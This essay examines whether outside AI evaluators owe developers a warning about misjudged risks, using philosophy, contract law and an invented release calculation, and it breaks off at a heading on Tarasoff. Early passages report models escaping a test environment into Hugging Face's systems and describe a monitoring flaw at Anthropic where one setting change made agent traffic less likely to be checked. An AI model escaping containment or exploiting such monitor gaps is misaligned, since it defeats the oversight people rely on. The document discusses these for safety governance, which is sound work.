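# The duty to tell AI developers about risks they have misjudged

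## What the question is and who is involved

A duty to warn is an obligation to tell someone about a danger to them or to others. It is easiest to defend when the person running the risk has been careless and a warning would fix the problem. The duty is less clear when nobody has been careless, as when a company tests a product properly, finds nothing wrong and is about to release it, but someone outside the company knows it is dangerous. Whether that outsider has to speak, to whom and how soon are old questions in ethics and law. They have become practical questions in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models now let outside organisations test them, and the testers sometimes learn things that the companies do not know.

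Such cases involve an informed party, the person or organisation that holds information about a risk, and an acting party, whose plan rests on a false belief about that risk. They also involve the people whom the plan may harm, who often belong to neither party. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models that the AI company OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. A common excuse for silence is that the acting party should have investigated the risk itself. That may be a fair thing to say to a developer, but the excuse is weaker when the plan may harm outsiders, who had no responsibility to investigate.

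### What external evaluators do and know

An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Researchers typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to measure what it can do or to look for bad behaviour, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer may respond to the results by adding safeguards or postponing a release. One of the best-known evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit. It tests, among other things, whether models can complete long tasks without human help and whether they can find and exploit security holes, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* explains. Most evaluators reach the model only through an API, the interface through which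 outside software sends it requests. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues date the first of these to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that both kinds of evaluation usually happen because a developer has opted in or is paying.

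An evaluator may know something that the developer does not for several reasons. It may have better tests, or specialist knowledge of a field such as biology or hacking. It may also just approach the system differently. METR's employee, for example, found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that had gone unnoticed, including a flaw where changing one software setting made the system misclassify its agents' traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. Some evaluators also see inside more than one company. METR's 2026 risk assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This breadth is useful, but it is also a reason for secrecy, since an evaluator could carry one company's know-how to its rivals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry. An evaluator that runs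 the test environment is also well placed to know when it has a fault. Such faults have been a concern since 2026, when models under test reached the systems of outside companies through misconfigured environments, in breaches that involved the testing company Irregular.

The developer usually knows far more about everything else. It trained the model and can inspect its inner workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders can often only send queries, and only at the developer's discretion. So the typical informed party in AI knows one important fact but lacks many others, and it can be wrong about what that fact means.

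### How a plan can be reasonable and mistaken

A reasonable mistake is a false belief supported by the evidence its holder has. The philosopher Kiesewetter (2011) gives an example in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. A patient will die without prompt treatment. After studying the evidence carefully, the doctor concludes that treatment A will cure the patient and treatment B will kill him. In fact, A would kill him and B would cure him, but a good doctor with the same evidence would give A.

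*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's terms for this. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of whatever the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. The doctor's choice is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. The standard has to be evidence rather than belief because otherwise, as Kiesewetter observes, people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth that their evidence overwhelmingly supports. A developer that dismisses a bad result from its own laboratory is making an unreasonable mistake.

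Philosophers disagree about which treatment the doctor "ought" to give. Objectivists say she ought to give B, because the facts settle the question. Perspectivists think her evidence settles it, so they say A. A duty to warn does not depend on which side is right, and a well-known puzzle that *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses helps explain why. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody at the surface knows which, and floodwater is coming. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. The person in charge sensibly decides to block neither. Then an adviser who knows where the miners are arrives and says to block shaft A. The adviser doesn't dispute the earlier reasoning, which was faultless on the evidence, but uses better information to answer the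 same question about what to do.

Kolodny and MacFarlane add a version that is closer to an evaluator's position. Here the adviser knows no more than anyone else about where the miners are, but understands how the water will behave. The adviser can see that leaving both shafts open will now save everyone if the miners are in A and drown everyone if they are in B, while if A is blocked, one miner will die either way. The advice is still to block A, though for a different reason, and it is still worth having. Kolodny and MacFarlane also point out that someone with good reason to think the adviser ill-informed or ill-disposed will not learn the truth just from hearing it. A warning may therefore have to include its evidence.

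### An invented release decision

In this hypothetical case, a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has some dangerous capability. It runs its own test, which catches the capability 60% of the time when it is there and never gives a false alarm, and the test finds nothing.

To see what the developer should now believe, imagine 1,000 models like this one. The capability is present in 200 of them, and the test catches 120 and misses 80. The other 800 do not have it, and all of them pass. That makes 880 models with a clean result, of which 80 are dangerous. As a formula:

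P(capability, given a clean test) = (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.88 = 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose release is worth +10 if the capability is absent and −80 if it is present, counting everybody's gains and losses, and waiting is worth 0. Then:

Expected value of release = (10/11 × 10) + (1/11 × −80) = 20/11, or about +1.8.

The developer calculates that release is better than waiting. Without the test it would have waited, because at the original 20% the same sum gives 8 − 16 = −8. But an evaluator has seen this particular model display the capability, so release is in fact worth −80. The developer can't find the error by rechecking its sums, because the error came from the test, which produced a false negative, meaning that a dangerous capability was present but undetected.

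More testing of the same kind might not help. If a second, independent run also came back clean, which would happen 40% of the time with a dangerous model, the estimate would fall to 1 in 26 and the expected value of release would rise to about +6.5. The developer would then be more confident but still wrong. If the test misses the capability for a systematic reason, such as not including the right kind of problem, repeating it adds no information.

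An evaluator's information can matter even when the evaluator is uncertain. In this example, releasing the model and waiting are equally good choices if the chance that it has the dangerous capability is 1 in 9, and the developer puts that chance at 1 in 11. Evidence only slightly more than 1.25 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one would therefore change the decision from release to waiting. The evidence can be this weak because the invented numbers put the developer's estimate close to the break-even point, and a wider gap would require stronger evidence. The example is still a reason to doubt that an evaluator may keep quiet until it has proof.

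By its own values, the developer would want to hear about the risk. If it could learn whether the model is safe before deciding, it would release in the 10 cases out of 11 where the model is safe and wait in the other. This would raise its expected value from about 1.8 to 100/11, or about 9.1. The argument depends on the −80 including other people's losses. A developer that left those out might release the model even after a warning, because information alone would not change its motives.

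### Lying, hiding, staying silent and failing to look

An evaluator can keep the developer ignorant in different ways, and not all of them are equally bad. It lies if it reports that its tests found no sign of the capability. The philosopher Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines a lie as requiring an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes is false or does not believe is true. The evaluator hides the fact if it deletes the transcripts in which the capability appeared, or steers the developer away from the test that would reveal it. Contract lawyers call this active concealment and class it as a form of fraud.

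Staying silent, or nondisclosure, involves neither. Chest of Books' *Definition And Nature Of Non Disclosure*, an extract from a treatise on contracts, describes the pure form as leaving out facts that the other party does not know, while doing nothing by word or act to mislead. The treatise distinguishes this from simple mistake because in nondisclosure the silent party knows that the other is in error. So an evaluator that has seen the capability, and assumes that the developer has seen it too, is not yet knowingly leaving the developer uninformed.

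Carson holds that withholding information amounts to deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption that would save her client a good deal of money. James Edwin Mahon, reviewing Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts this, because the existence of an expectation does not prove that the adviser intends her client to believe anything false. Mahon seems right about intention, but the adviser has failed her client whether or not she has deceived him. An evaluator that a developer hires to look for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position. If it finds one and leaves it out of the report, the developer will conclude that it found none. An evaluator that came across the same capability while testing translation quality has given no assurance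 that it would report dangerous capabilities, so any duty to do so must come from somewhere else.

Failing to look is different again, because the party never becomes fully informed. American courts treat some failures to look as equivalent to knowledge, and call them wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court gave two requirements: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The developer in the invented case meets neither requirement, since it thought the capability unlikely and ran a test. An evaluator that saw the first signs of the capability and stopped the run so as to have nothing to report would come much closer to meeting them. Developers face this temptation too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers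 in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress documentation of dangers where no rule requires records and outside scrutiny. A duty to warn that bound only those who already know would add to that incentive, because knowing less would be the easiest way to comply.

### Whom to tell

The obvious party to warn is the developer, which can fix the problem or delay the release. But a developer consists of many people, and Charnock and colleagues distinguish between raising a concern with a senior employee responsible for safety and raising it with an oversight body such as the board. A warning that goes only to the safety employee may never reach the people who set the release date.

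A second possibility is to tell the people at risk, who can sometimes protect themselves if someone can identify them. With AI models, this group includes other companies. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a model's API affects both the model's maker and every business that has built a product on it, and that there was no settled practice about which of them to tell. Models from different developers may also share the same flaw. Methods for getting round one model's safeguards often work on others, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls for channels that carry outsiders' findings to all the parties who may need to act.

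A public authority may be able to make a developer act on a warning it has ignored, if the authority has the legal power to do so and staff who can judge the claim. Public disclosure reaches everyone at risk at once, but it also reaches people who might exploit the danger. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that general descriptions of a risk can usually be made public without harming security, but that details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. A duty of confidentiality to a developer may therefore rule out publication but still allow a private warning to that developer.

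### Questions to ask of each case

Cases from medicine, engineering, finance and AI differ in so many ways that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

- Who knew about the danger, how sure were they, and did they realise that the acting party did not know?
- Why was the acting party mistaken? It may have had misleading evidence, or it may have ignored good evidence.
- What reason was there for silence? A promise of confidentiality, a contract, a commercial advantage and a fear of helping attackers are all reasons, but they do not have equal weight.
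- Who was told, and when? In the invented case a warning before release saves 80; a warning a month later may save very little.
- What followed, for the people at risk and for whoever spoke or kept quiet?

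## When silence about another's mistake is allowed: an unsafe bridge, a corn seller and a tobacco buyer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a traveller who is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. He uses the case to work out when one person may interfere with another's choices. If the bridge is certain to give way and there is no time for a warning, Mill thinks that anyone may seize the traveller and turn him back. This doesn't infringe his liberty, in Mill's view, because being free means doing what one wants, and the traveller doesn't want to fall into the water. If there is only a risk, the traveller may have a good reason to take it, and only he can judge whether it is good enough. Other people should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

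Mill is discussing what a bystander may do, so his argument doesn't establish a duty to warn. But it shows why a warning is much easier to justify than force, because the traveller still makes the decision, with better information. Mill similarly argues that the law may require warning labels on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous.

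Suppose the traveller has looked the bridge over carefully and found nothing wrong, because the rot is in the supports underneath. A carpenter on the bank has seen the rot. The traveller's belief that the bridge is safe is a reasonable mistake, so the carpenter cannot excuse his silence by saying that the traveller should have looked. But the traveller's carefulness can't create a duty to warn, since a careless traveller would drown too. If the carpenter has a duty, it is because he can prevent a death by shouting.

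In the introductory chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill holds that people can cause evil by inaction as well as by action, and that society may hold someone responsible for not saving a life when it was obviously their duty to do so. He adds that making people answerable for failing to prevent evil is the exception, and calls for much more caution than punishing those who do harm. He also limits his protection of private choices to conduct that affects only the person choosing, or others who have given their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Mill's lone traveller may still choose to cross the unsafe bridge after a warning, but a developer that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk, and it cannot claim the same freedom on behalf of people who never agreed.

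### Easy rescue and helpful information

The best-known argument for a duty to help comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who in 1972 described someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes and save the child. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Many philosophers reject the principle because it seems to require people in rich countries to give away most of what they have. Far fewer deny that the walker must save the child, and that is enough to support a duty of easy rescue, which applies when the harm is grave, the help is likely to work and the rescuer has to give up little. Giving a warning can be even easier than wading into the pond, since the carpenter only has to speak.

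T. M. Scanlon argues for a similar duty on different grounds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, one compares different people's objections to it. Someone in serious danger has a stronger objection to a principle that lets others ignore the danger than a person who could help with little sacrifice has to a principle that requires helping. Scanlon concludes that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when one could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

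Scanlon then considers a case with no emergency. While talking with someone, I realise that I have information that would save her a great deal of time and effort in her life's main project. He thinks it would be wrong to keep it from her simply out of indifference, when there is no compelling reason to do so. The example separates a duty to inform from a duty to save lives. Unlike most things people can give, information stays with the giver, so a refusal to share it needs some explanation other than that the giver needed it.

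If a duty to speak exists even when only someone's time is at stake, it should be stronger when lives are. An evaluator that has seen a model display a dangerous capability, and can email the developer about it, seems to easily meet the conditions of both of Scanlon's principles. However, real cases are often less simple than his examples, in which the speaker knows the truth, loses almost nothing by speaking and has one obvious person to tell.

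### High costs, weak evidence and too many errors

Neither of Scanlon's principles requires a large sacrifice. The duty to warn is harder to defend if the carpenter would lose his job for criticising his employer's bridge, although a traveller's life may still outweigh a job. Scanlon also counts the sacrifices a person has already made, so small demands cannot add up to an unlimited one. An evaluator with five staff may therefore owe a developer a clear account of what it saw, but not six months of unpaid work to find the cause.

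How much someone stands to lose by speaking often depends on how they speak. An evaluator who publishes a finding might be sued, whereas telling the developer privately might take an hour. The risk of a lawsuit is then a reason to warn the developer privately, and does not excuse saying nothing. The kind of loss may also matter. Losing a salary is different from losing a profit that depends on other people remaining ignorant, though the philosophers in Cicero's story below disagree about whether the second kind of loss should count at all.

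Uncertainty creates another difficulty, because a false warning does harm too. The invented release decision from the previous section can show how much. There, releasing a safe model was worth 10, releasing a dangerous one was worth −80 and waiting was worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the evaluator and the developer know between them. Without a warning the developer will release. If a warning makes it wait, the warning saves 80 when the model is dangerous and forfeits 10 when it is safe:

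Value of the warning = 80p − 10(1 − p) = 90p − 10.

This is positive only if *p* is above 1/9, the same break-even point as before. But suppose that the developer can respond by running a decisive check that costs 1. It can then still release a safe model, and the sum becomes:

Value of the warning = 80p − 1.

Now the warning is worth giving whenever *p* is above 1/80, or 1.25%. An informed party with weak evidence should therefore consider what the acting party could do with it. Saying "We saw this in two runs out of 300, and here are the transcripts" encourages the developer to check, while saying "do not release" encourages a delay that the evidence may not justify. If there is a good chance that the developer will ignore the warning, the expected benefit of a true warning and the expected harm of a false alarm shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same unless speaking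 has a downside of its own. Repeated false alarms are a more serious problem, because they may lead the developer to ignore a later true warning.

A further objection is that a duty to correct every error would leave no time for anything else and would make people insufferable. This is a good argument against a general duty to improve other people's beliefs. It has much less force against a duty that applies only when someone knows that a particular plan rests on a particular mistake, that the mistake may cause grave harm, and that speaking up would probably prevent that harm. Most errors fail at least one of these conditions. For example, the traveller's mistaken views on astronomy are unlikely to cause grave harm, so the carpenter has no duty to correct them.

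Several people on the bank may have seen the rotten supports, each expecting another to shout. If they all stay silent, the traveller may die, while redundant warnings would do him very little harm. When a warning is easy to give, each person should speak unless they have good reason to believe that someone else already has.

### The corn seller at Rhodes

The oldest detailed debate on the subject is in Cicero's *De Officiis* (On Duties), written in 44 BC. Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings a large cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food prices are extremely high. On the way he has passed other grain ships heading there, which the Rhodians don't know about. The merchant wonders whether he must tell them or may keep quiet and sell at the highest price he can get.

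Cicero gives the two sides to Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater, both Stoic philosophers. Antipater thinks that a buyer should know everything the seller knows. He argues that people are born into a society whose interest is also their own, so the merchant has a duty to serve his fellow human beings, and hiding from hungry people that plenty of corn is on its way would violate that duty. The argument is strongest for a Rhodian family about to sell its furniture for a week's bread. If the family knew about the corn, it could wait two days and keep the furniture, so the merchant gains from the sale only because the family doesn't know.

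Diogenes replies that not revealing something is different from concealing it. He isn't revealing the nature of the gods either, which would be far more useful to his listener than the price of wheat, and nobody accuses him of hiding it. A seller must declare defects where the law requires it and must not misrepresent anything, but beyond that he may sell his goods as well as he can. If human fellowship ruled this out, Diogenes adds, it would also rule out private property, and people would have to give their goods away.

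In an eighteenth-century treatise on sales, the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier wrote that most writers on natural law thought Cicero's merchant did nothing unjust. The reporter of the US Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) translated Pothier's discussion at length in a footnote. On Pothier's account, the profit rewarded the merchant for reaching the market first and for the risk that an accident might have delayed him until prices had fallen. There is also a benefit to the Rhodians, because the hope of a high price makes ships hurry to a famine. A merchant who had to announce the ships behind him would have less reason to hurry next time.

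Pothier was not wholly persuaded. He imagined a merchant selling grain at 100 livres a cask, knowing it would be worth 20 in two days, and doubted that anyone could honestly regard 100 livres as a fair price. His doubt depends on the fall in price being large, certain and very near. He still thought that no court should hear the buyers' complaint, because commerce would suffer if people could undo their bargains so easily. He distinguished what conscience requires from what a court should enforce, and the same distinction matters for warnings about danger.

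Cicero's second example is closer to a warning about danger. A man is selling a house that he alone knows to be unhealthy, full of vermin and built of such bad timber that it may collapse. Antipater thinks that saying nothing while a buyer rushes into a mistake is worse than refusing to show a lost traveller the way, because the seller is deliberately leading the buyer astray. Diogenes answers that nobody forced the buyer to buy, that he could use his own judgment, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to shout "Here is an unsanitary house for sale". This is much less convincing than what he says about the corn, because the buyer's judgment is of little use against rot that only the owner knows about, and a collapse could injure people as well as lose the buyer money.

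Cicero decides against both sellers. He agrees with Diogenes that merely keeping quiet is not concealment, but defines concealment as trying, for one's own profit, to keep others from learning something it is in their interest to know. By that definition, an evaluator that hides a finding to keep a profitable contract is concealing it. An evaluator that stays silent because it promised confidentiality, or because it fears helping an attacker, is not concealing anything in Cicero's sense, though its silence may be wrong for another reason.

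Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, treated the house and the corn differently. He held that a seller must reveal a hidden defect that would cause the buyer loss or danger, such as an unstable house or poisonous food. But a corn seller who knows that more corn is coming does no injustice by charging the current price, although it would be more virtuous to tell the buyers or charge them less. Pothier thought that Aquinas let sellers hide too much. The distinction is still useful for a duty to warn, because a person can accept everything Diogenes says about prices and still think that the owner must mention the timber.

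### The tobacco buyer at New Orleans

The US Supreme Court heard a real version of the corn case in *Laidlaw v. Organ*, except that the buyer was the informed party. On the evening of Saturday 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining over tobacco in New Orleans with Francis Girault, a partner in the firm of Peter Laidlaw & Co. Britain and the United States were at war, and a British blockade had held down the price of American exports. That night three men returned from the British fleet with news that negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of them had a brother who was to receive a third of the profits from Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ early the next morning.

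Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise. Girault, who had not heard about the treaty, asked whether there was any news that might raise the price of the tobacco. The record contains no evidence that Organ said anything false, and Laidlaw's lawyer told the court that Organ had stayed silent. Organ and Girault agreed on the sale of 111 hogsheads, large barrels weighing about 120,000 pounds in total, for $7,544.69. At eight o'clock a handbill made the news public. The value of the tobacco rose by 30 to 50%, or about $2,260 to $3,770 on that price. The firm at first accepted the sale, then took the tobacco back by force, and Organ sued.

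Laidlaw's lawyer, Charles Jared Ingersoll, argued that staying silent when asked a direct question was as deceptive as giving a false answer. Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, replied that Girault should have insisted on an answer if he wanted one. Key said that Organ had done nothing worse than get up earlier and be better informed, and that the other side was asking for "a romantic equality" that no two traders ever have.

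Chief Justice John Marshall held that a buyer who alone knew of outside circumstances that might affect the price did not have to tell the seller. He reasoned that the opposite rule would be hard to keep within proper limits where both parties have equal means of finding out. But he added that each party must take care not to say or do anything tending to "impose upon" the other, meaning to trick him. The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ. Marshall ruled that the jury should have decided whether Organ had tricked Girault, and sent the case back for a new trial.

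Organ lost the judgment he had won in the lower court because he might have misled Girault after being asked, though people often cite the case as establishing a right to profit from silence. The general rule also depends on both sides having equal access to the information, which is doubtful even on these facts. Ingersoll said that the men from the fleet had a monopoly on the news, and it is hard to see how Girault could have discovered it at sunrise. An evaluator with a better test than the developer's is in a similar position to Organ. If the developer has never heard of the method, it does not have equal access to the result, and Marshall's reason for permitting silence doesn't apply.

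### Information that someone paid to find

The most influential modern defence of silence in bargaining is *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), by Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale. Kronman distinguished information that people acquire deliberately from information that they acquire casually. People acquire information deliberately when they spend time or money that they would not have spent without the chance of learning it. A securities analyst does this by studying a company's performance. A businessman who overhears something valuable on a bus acquires it casually, because he would have taken the bus anyway.

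Kronman argued that a right to stay silent works like a property right. If the analyst had to tell the seller what the shares were worth before buying them, the analyst could not profit from the research and would stop doing it. Other people would also lose, because trades by well-informed buyers move prices towards their correct level. When a trader learns early that a harvest has failed and starts buying grain, the rising price leads others to use less before the shortage arrives. A duty to share a remark overheard on a bus would not discourage research, because the listener heard it by chance. Kronman therefore thought the law should require people to disclose what they learned by luck, but not what they deliberately set out to learn.

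It is unclear which side of this line Organ falls on. He may have cultivated friends who could bring him news, or he may have been lucky. Kronman accepted that courts would struggle to tell in each case, and preferred rules for whole classes of information. Traders often search deliberately for market news, so it makes sense to let them keep it to themselves as a general rule. Homeowners, by contrast, learn about termites by living with them, or pay for an inspection to protect their own property. They would still have that reason to inspect even if they later had to tell a buyer what they found.

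One objection is that some information is hardly worth the effort of producing it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that learning a fact slightly before everyone else can make a person rich without making society any richer. Organ's advantage was of this kind, because the whole city was about to read the handbill, and learning the news early mainly moved a few thousand dollars from the seller to him.

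Kronman's argument does not justify an evaluator's silence about physical danger, which is not what he was writing about. On a simple reading, it would protect an evaluator that spends $500,000 developing a test, finds that a model can help people make a dangerous pathogen, and stays silent, because the evaluator acquired that information deliberately. The worry about funding behind this reading is reasonable, since an evaluator that has to give its findings away may be unable to pay for the next test, and fewer hazards will then come to light.

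A silent trader still passes on some of what he knows to the market, because his purchases raise the price. If an evaluator stays silent, the developer releases the model as it would have if nobody had done the research, so the public gets no benefit from the $500,000. Organ gained what Laidlaw lost on the tobacco. But if a dangerous model harms people, nobody gains what they lose, and most of them had no part in any bargain with the evaluator.

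Letting evaluators withhold dangers they find is also a poor way to fund research on hazards. The developer, a government or a charity can instead agree on a fee before the work starts and pay it whatever the evaluator finds. An evaluator can usually disclose a danger without handing over the test, much as the carpenter can say that the supports are rotten without teaching the traveller carpentry, so it still has something to sell. Finding the danger first and then demanding money to reveal it is much harder to defend, because the price would depend on how many people the silence might hurt. Kronman's argument supports paying for the search, but it doesn't give an evaluator the right to withhold the result.

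Payment does not fully answer one concern, which is that developers who can always count on free warnings from outsiders may spend less on looking for hazards themselves. Commerce usually handles this by letting careless buyers bear their own losses, so that they learn to inspect what they buy. Here, the losses would fall on the wrong people. A developer that has tested too little should be held accountable through regulation or liability, and the evaluator should still tell it what is wrong.

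Even Kronman's rule gives an evaluator no right to stay silent about a hazard it finds by accident. If researchers testing translation quality come across instructions for making a pathogen, their work was meant to produce information about translation, and they found the instructions by chance, as someone might overhear a remark on a bus.

### When American law requires a party to speak

American law now has exceptions to Marshall's rule for buyers and sellers. The main ones appear in the *Restatements*, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but do not have to. Section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* describes when silence has the same effect as stating that the undisclosed fact does not exist, which may allow the mistaken party to cancel the contract. Section 551 of the *Restatement (Second)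 of Torts* overlaps heavily with section 161 and makes a silent party liable for damages, but only if that party had a duty to disclose.

Half-truths are the clearest exception. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the sellers had advertised houses as income-producing apartments without mentioning that the conversions broke the zoning rules. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that someone who speaks on a point, voluntarily or in answer to a question, must disclose all the important facts about it. Massachusetts courts still held in 2026 that half-truths can be grounds for a lawsuit, though bare silence is not. An evaluator that reports the reassuring results of a test and omits the alarming ones would break this rule.

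Under section 551, a party to a transaction who learns that an earlier statement is now untrue or misleading must also take reasonable care to correct it before the deal is complete. Suppose an evaluator tells a developer on Monday that a model failed every hacking task, then discovers on Thursday that a configuration error had stopped the model from using its tools. The evaluator was honest on Monday, but it is no longer being honest if it lets the developer keep relying on the result after Thursday.

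Relationships of trust create a wider duty to disclose, because the trusting party has a good reason not to check. A trustee who buys property from a beneficiary cannot rely on the beneficiary to discover its true value. The law does not normally treat friendliness between two companies as a relationship of this kind, and a developer that hires an evaluator does not automatically become its beneficiary. Some professions have duties that go beyond all these rules.

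The exception for known mistakes about basic facts is the most relevant here, because it can apply to someone who has said nothing and owes the other party no special loyalty. Section 161 applies when disclosure would correct the other party's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and silence would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Section 551 adds a test of expectations. Casebriefs' *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc* explains that the duty covers basic facts that the seller knows the buyer is mistaken about and that a reasonable buyer in that relationship would expect to hear. Both rules could still allow Organ's silence, since a tobacco merchant doesn't usually expect rivals to share their news. A family buying a house, however, may well expect the owner to mention a serious fault.

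Two court decisions about termites show how far the law has moved. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a seller liable for keeping quiet about an infestation. It reasoned that it could not make special rules for termites, and it did not want liability to depend on how likely buyers were to discover each possible defect. Four decades later, in *Hill v. Jones*, an Arizona court held that sellers could be liable for such silence (Meyerson, 1986). A couple had agreed to buy a house for $72,000 and noticed a ripple in its teak floor. They asked whether it was termite damage, and one of the sellers said it was water damage. A broken water heater had damaged that part of the house. But the sellers also had papers showing old, unrepaired termite damage, and exterminators had treated live termites twice while they owned the house. The sellers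 told neither the buyers nor the termite inspector, who missed the damage because a large plant covered it. Repairing the floor alone would have cost about $5,000.

The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the appeal court revived it and held that a home seller must disclose known facts that materially affect the property's value if the buyer does not know them and cannot readily observe them. The buyers had seen termite damage before and had done little to investigate, but the court left it to a jury to decide how much that mattered. Meyerson also noted that under Arizona law a buyer's question can create a duty to disclose a fact that would not otherwise be important enough to require disclosure. Girault's question at sunrise would have counted for much more under that rule. Meyerson observed that Pennsylvania had limited its duty to dangerous defects. This is close to the distinction Aquinas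 drew.

For evaluators, the most important limit is that section 551 covers only the parties to a transaction. *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (Justice Lent, 1981) concerned a bank that had lent a company more than $1.4 million and controlled the account into which the company's income was supposed to go. The company's president secretly diverted some of that income. The company's outside accountants knew, but kept bringing the bank lists of cheques to approve as if nothing were wrong. When the bank noticed a discrepancy and questioned them, one said he would look into it and the other said nothing. The bank lost more than $100,000.

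The Oregon Supreme Court held that the accountants owed the bank no duty under section 551, because they were not parties to the bank's deal with the company. They might still be liable for deceit, which does not require a transaction between the deceiver and the person deceived. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the accountants had intended to mislead the bank. Knowing that they were misleading it would be enough. By analogy, an evaluator working for a developer might owe no duty under section 551 to the developer's customers, investors or neighbours if it only stayed silent, but it could still be liable if it helped to mislead them.

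Product liability law often requires manufacturers to warn people about dangers in their products (Craswell, 2006). That duty falls on the company that makes the product, and an evaluator does not make the models it tests.

### No general duty to rescue

Outside bargains and special relationships, a bystander in common-law countries such as England and the United States traditionally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* illustrates this rule with a failure to warn. A blind man is about to step in front of a car, and a passer-by could stop him with a word or a touch, without slowing down. If the passer-by does nothing and the car hits the man, the passer-by is not liable.

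This result is strange next to the termite cases. In America, a seller who keeps quiet about termites in a floor may have to pay for the repairs, but a bystander who doesn't warn a blind man about an oncoming car owes nothing. The best explanation is that the rule for sellers exists to prevent them from profiting from a mistake they know the buyer is making, whereas the bystander takes nothing from the blind man. Section 551 also belongs to a chapter of the *Restatement* that deals only with financial loss. This explains why the rules differ without showing that a floor matters more than a life, and it is a good reason not to infer from the absence of legal liability that silence is morally acceptable.

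Defenders of the rule raise practical problems. If fifty people saw the blind man, a court would have to decide which of them to blame. Juries would have to guess what each one noticed in a few seconds, and fear of being sued might lead people to attempt rescues they are not competent to carry out. These problems are smaller when one organisation has a written record of a hazard and weeks to report it. Many European countries, including France and Germany, make it a crime to refuse easy help to someone in danger, and Vermont and Minnesota have similar but milder laws, so legislators there evidently think the problems can be solved.

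The American rule also has exceptions that could apply to an evaluator. A person whose own conduct has created a danger, even innocently, must usually take reasonable care to prevent the harm. An evaluator whose test environment has let a model escape could therefore have this duty. Someone who takes on a service that protects third parties may also be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if those third parties suffer physical harm because others relied on the work. A safety evaluation might count as such a service, depending on what the evaluator promised and who relied on the evaluation.

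Even where no exception applies, Mill accepts that society may have good reasons not to enforce a duty, including that enforcement would do more harm than it prevented. In such cases, he writes, people should judge themselves "all the more rigidly", because nobody else can hold them to account.

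## Dangers learned in confidence: a therapist, a space shuttle and an apartment building

American law usually lets a bystander keep quiet about a stranger's danger, but it sometimes requires professionals to act because of the work they have taken on. That work often includes a promise of secrecy. A therapist may hear a patient's threat against someone only because the patient expected it to be kept secret. The leading decision on what the therapist owes the threatened person is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

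### The threat to Tatiana Tarasoff

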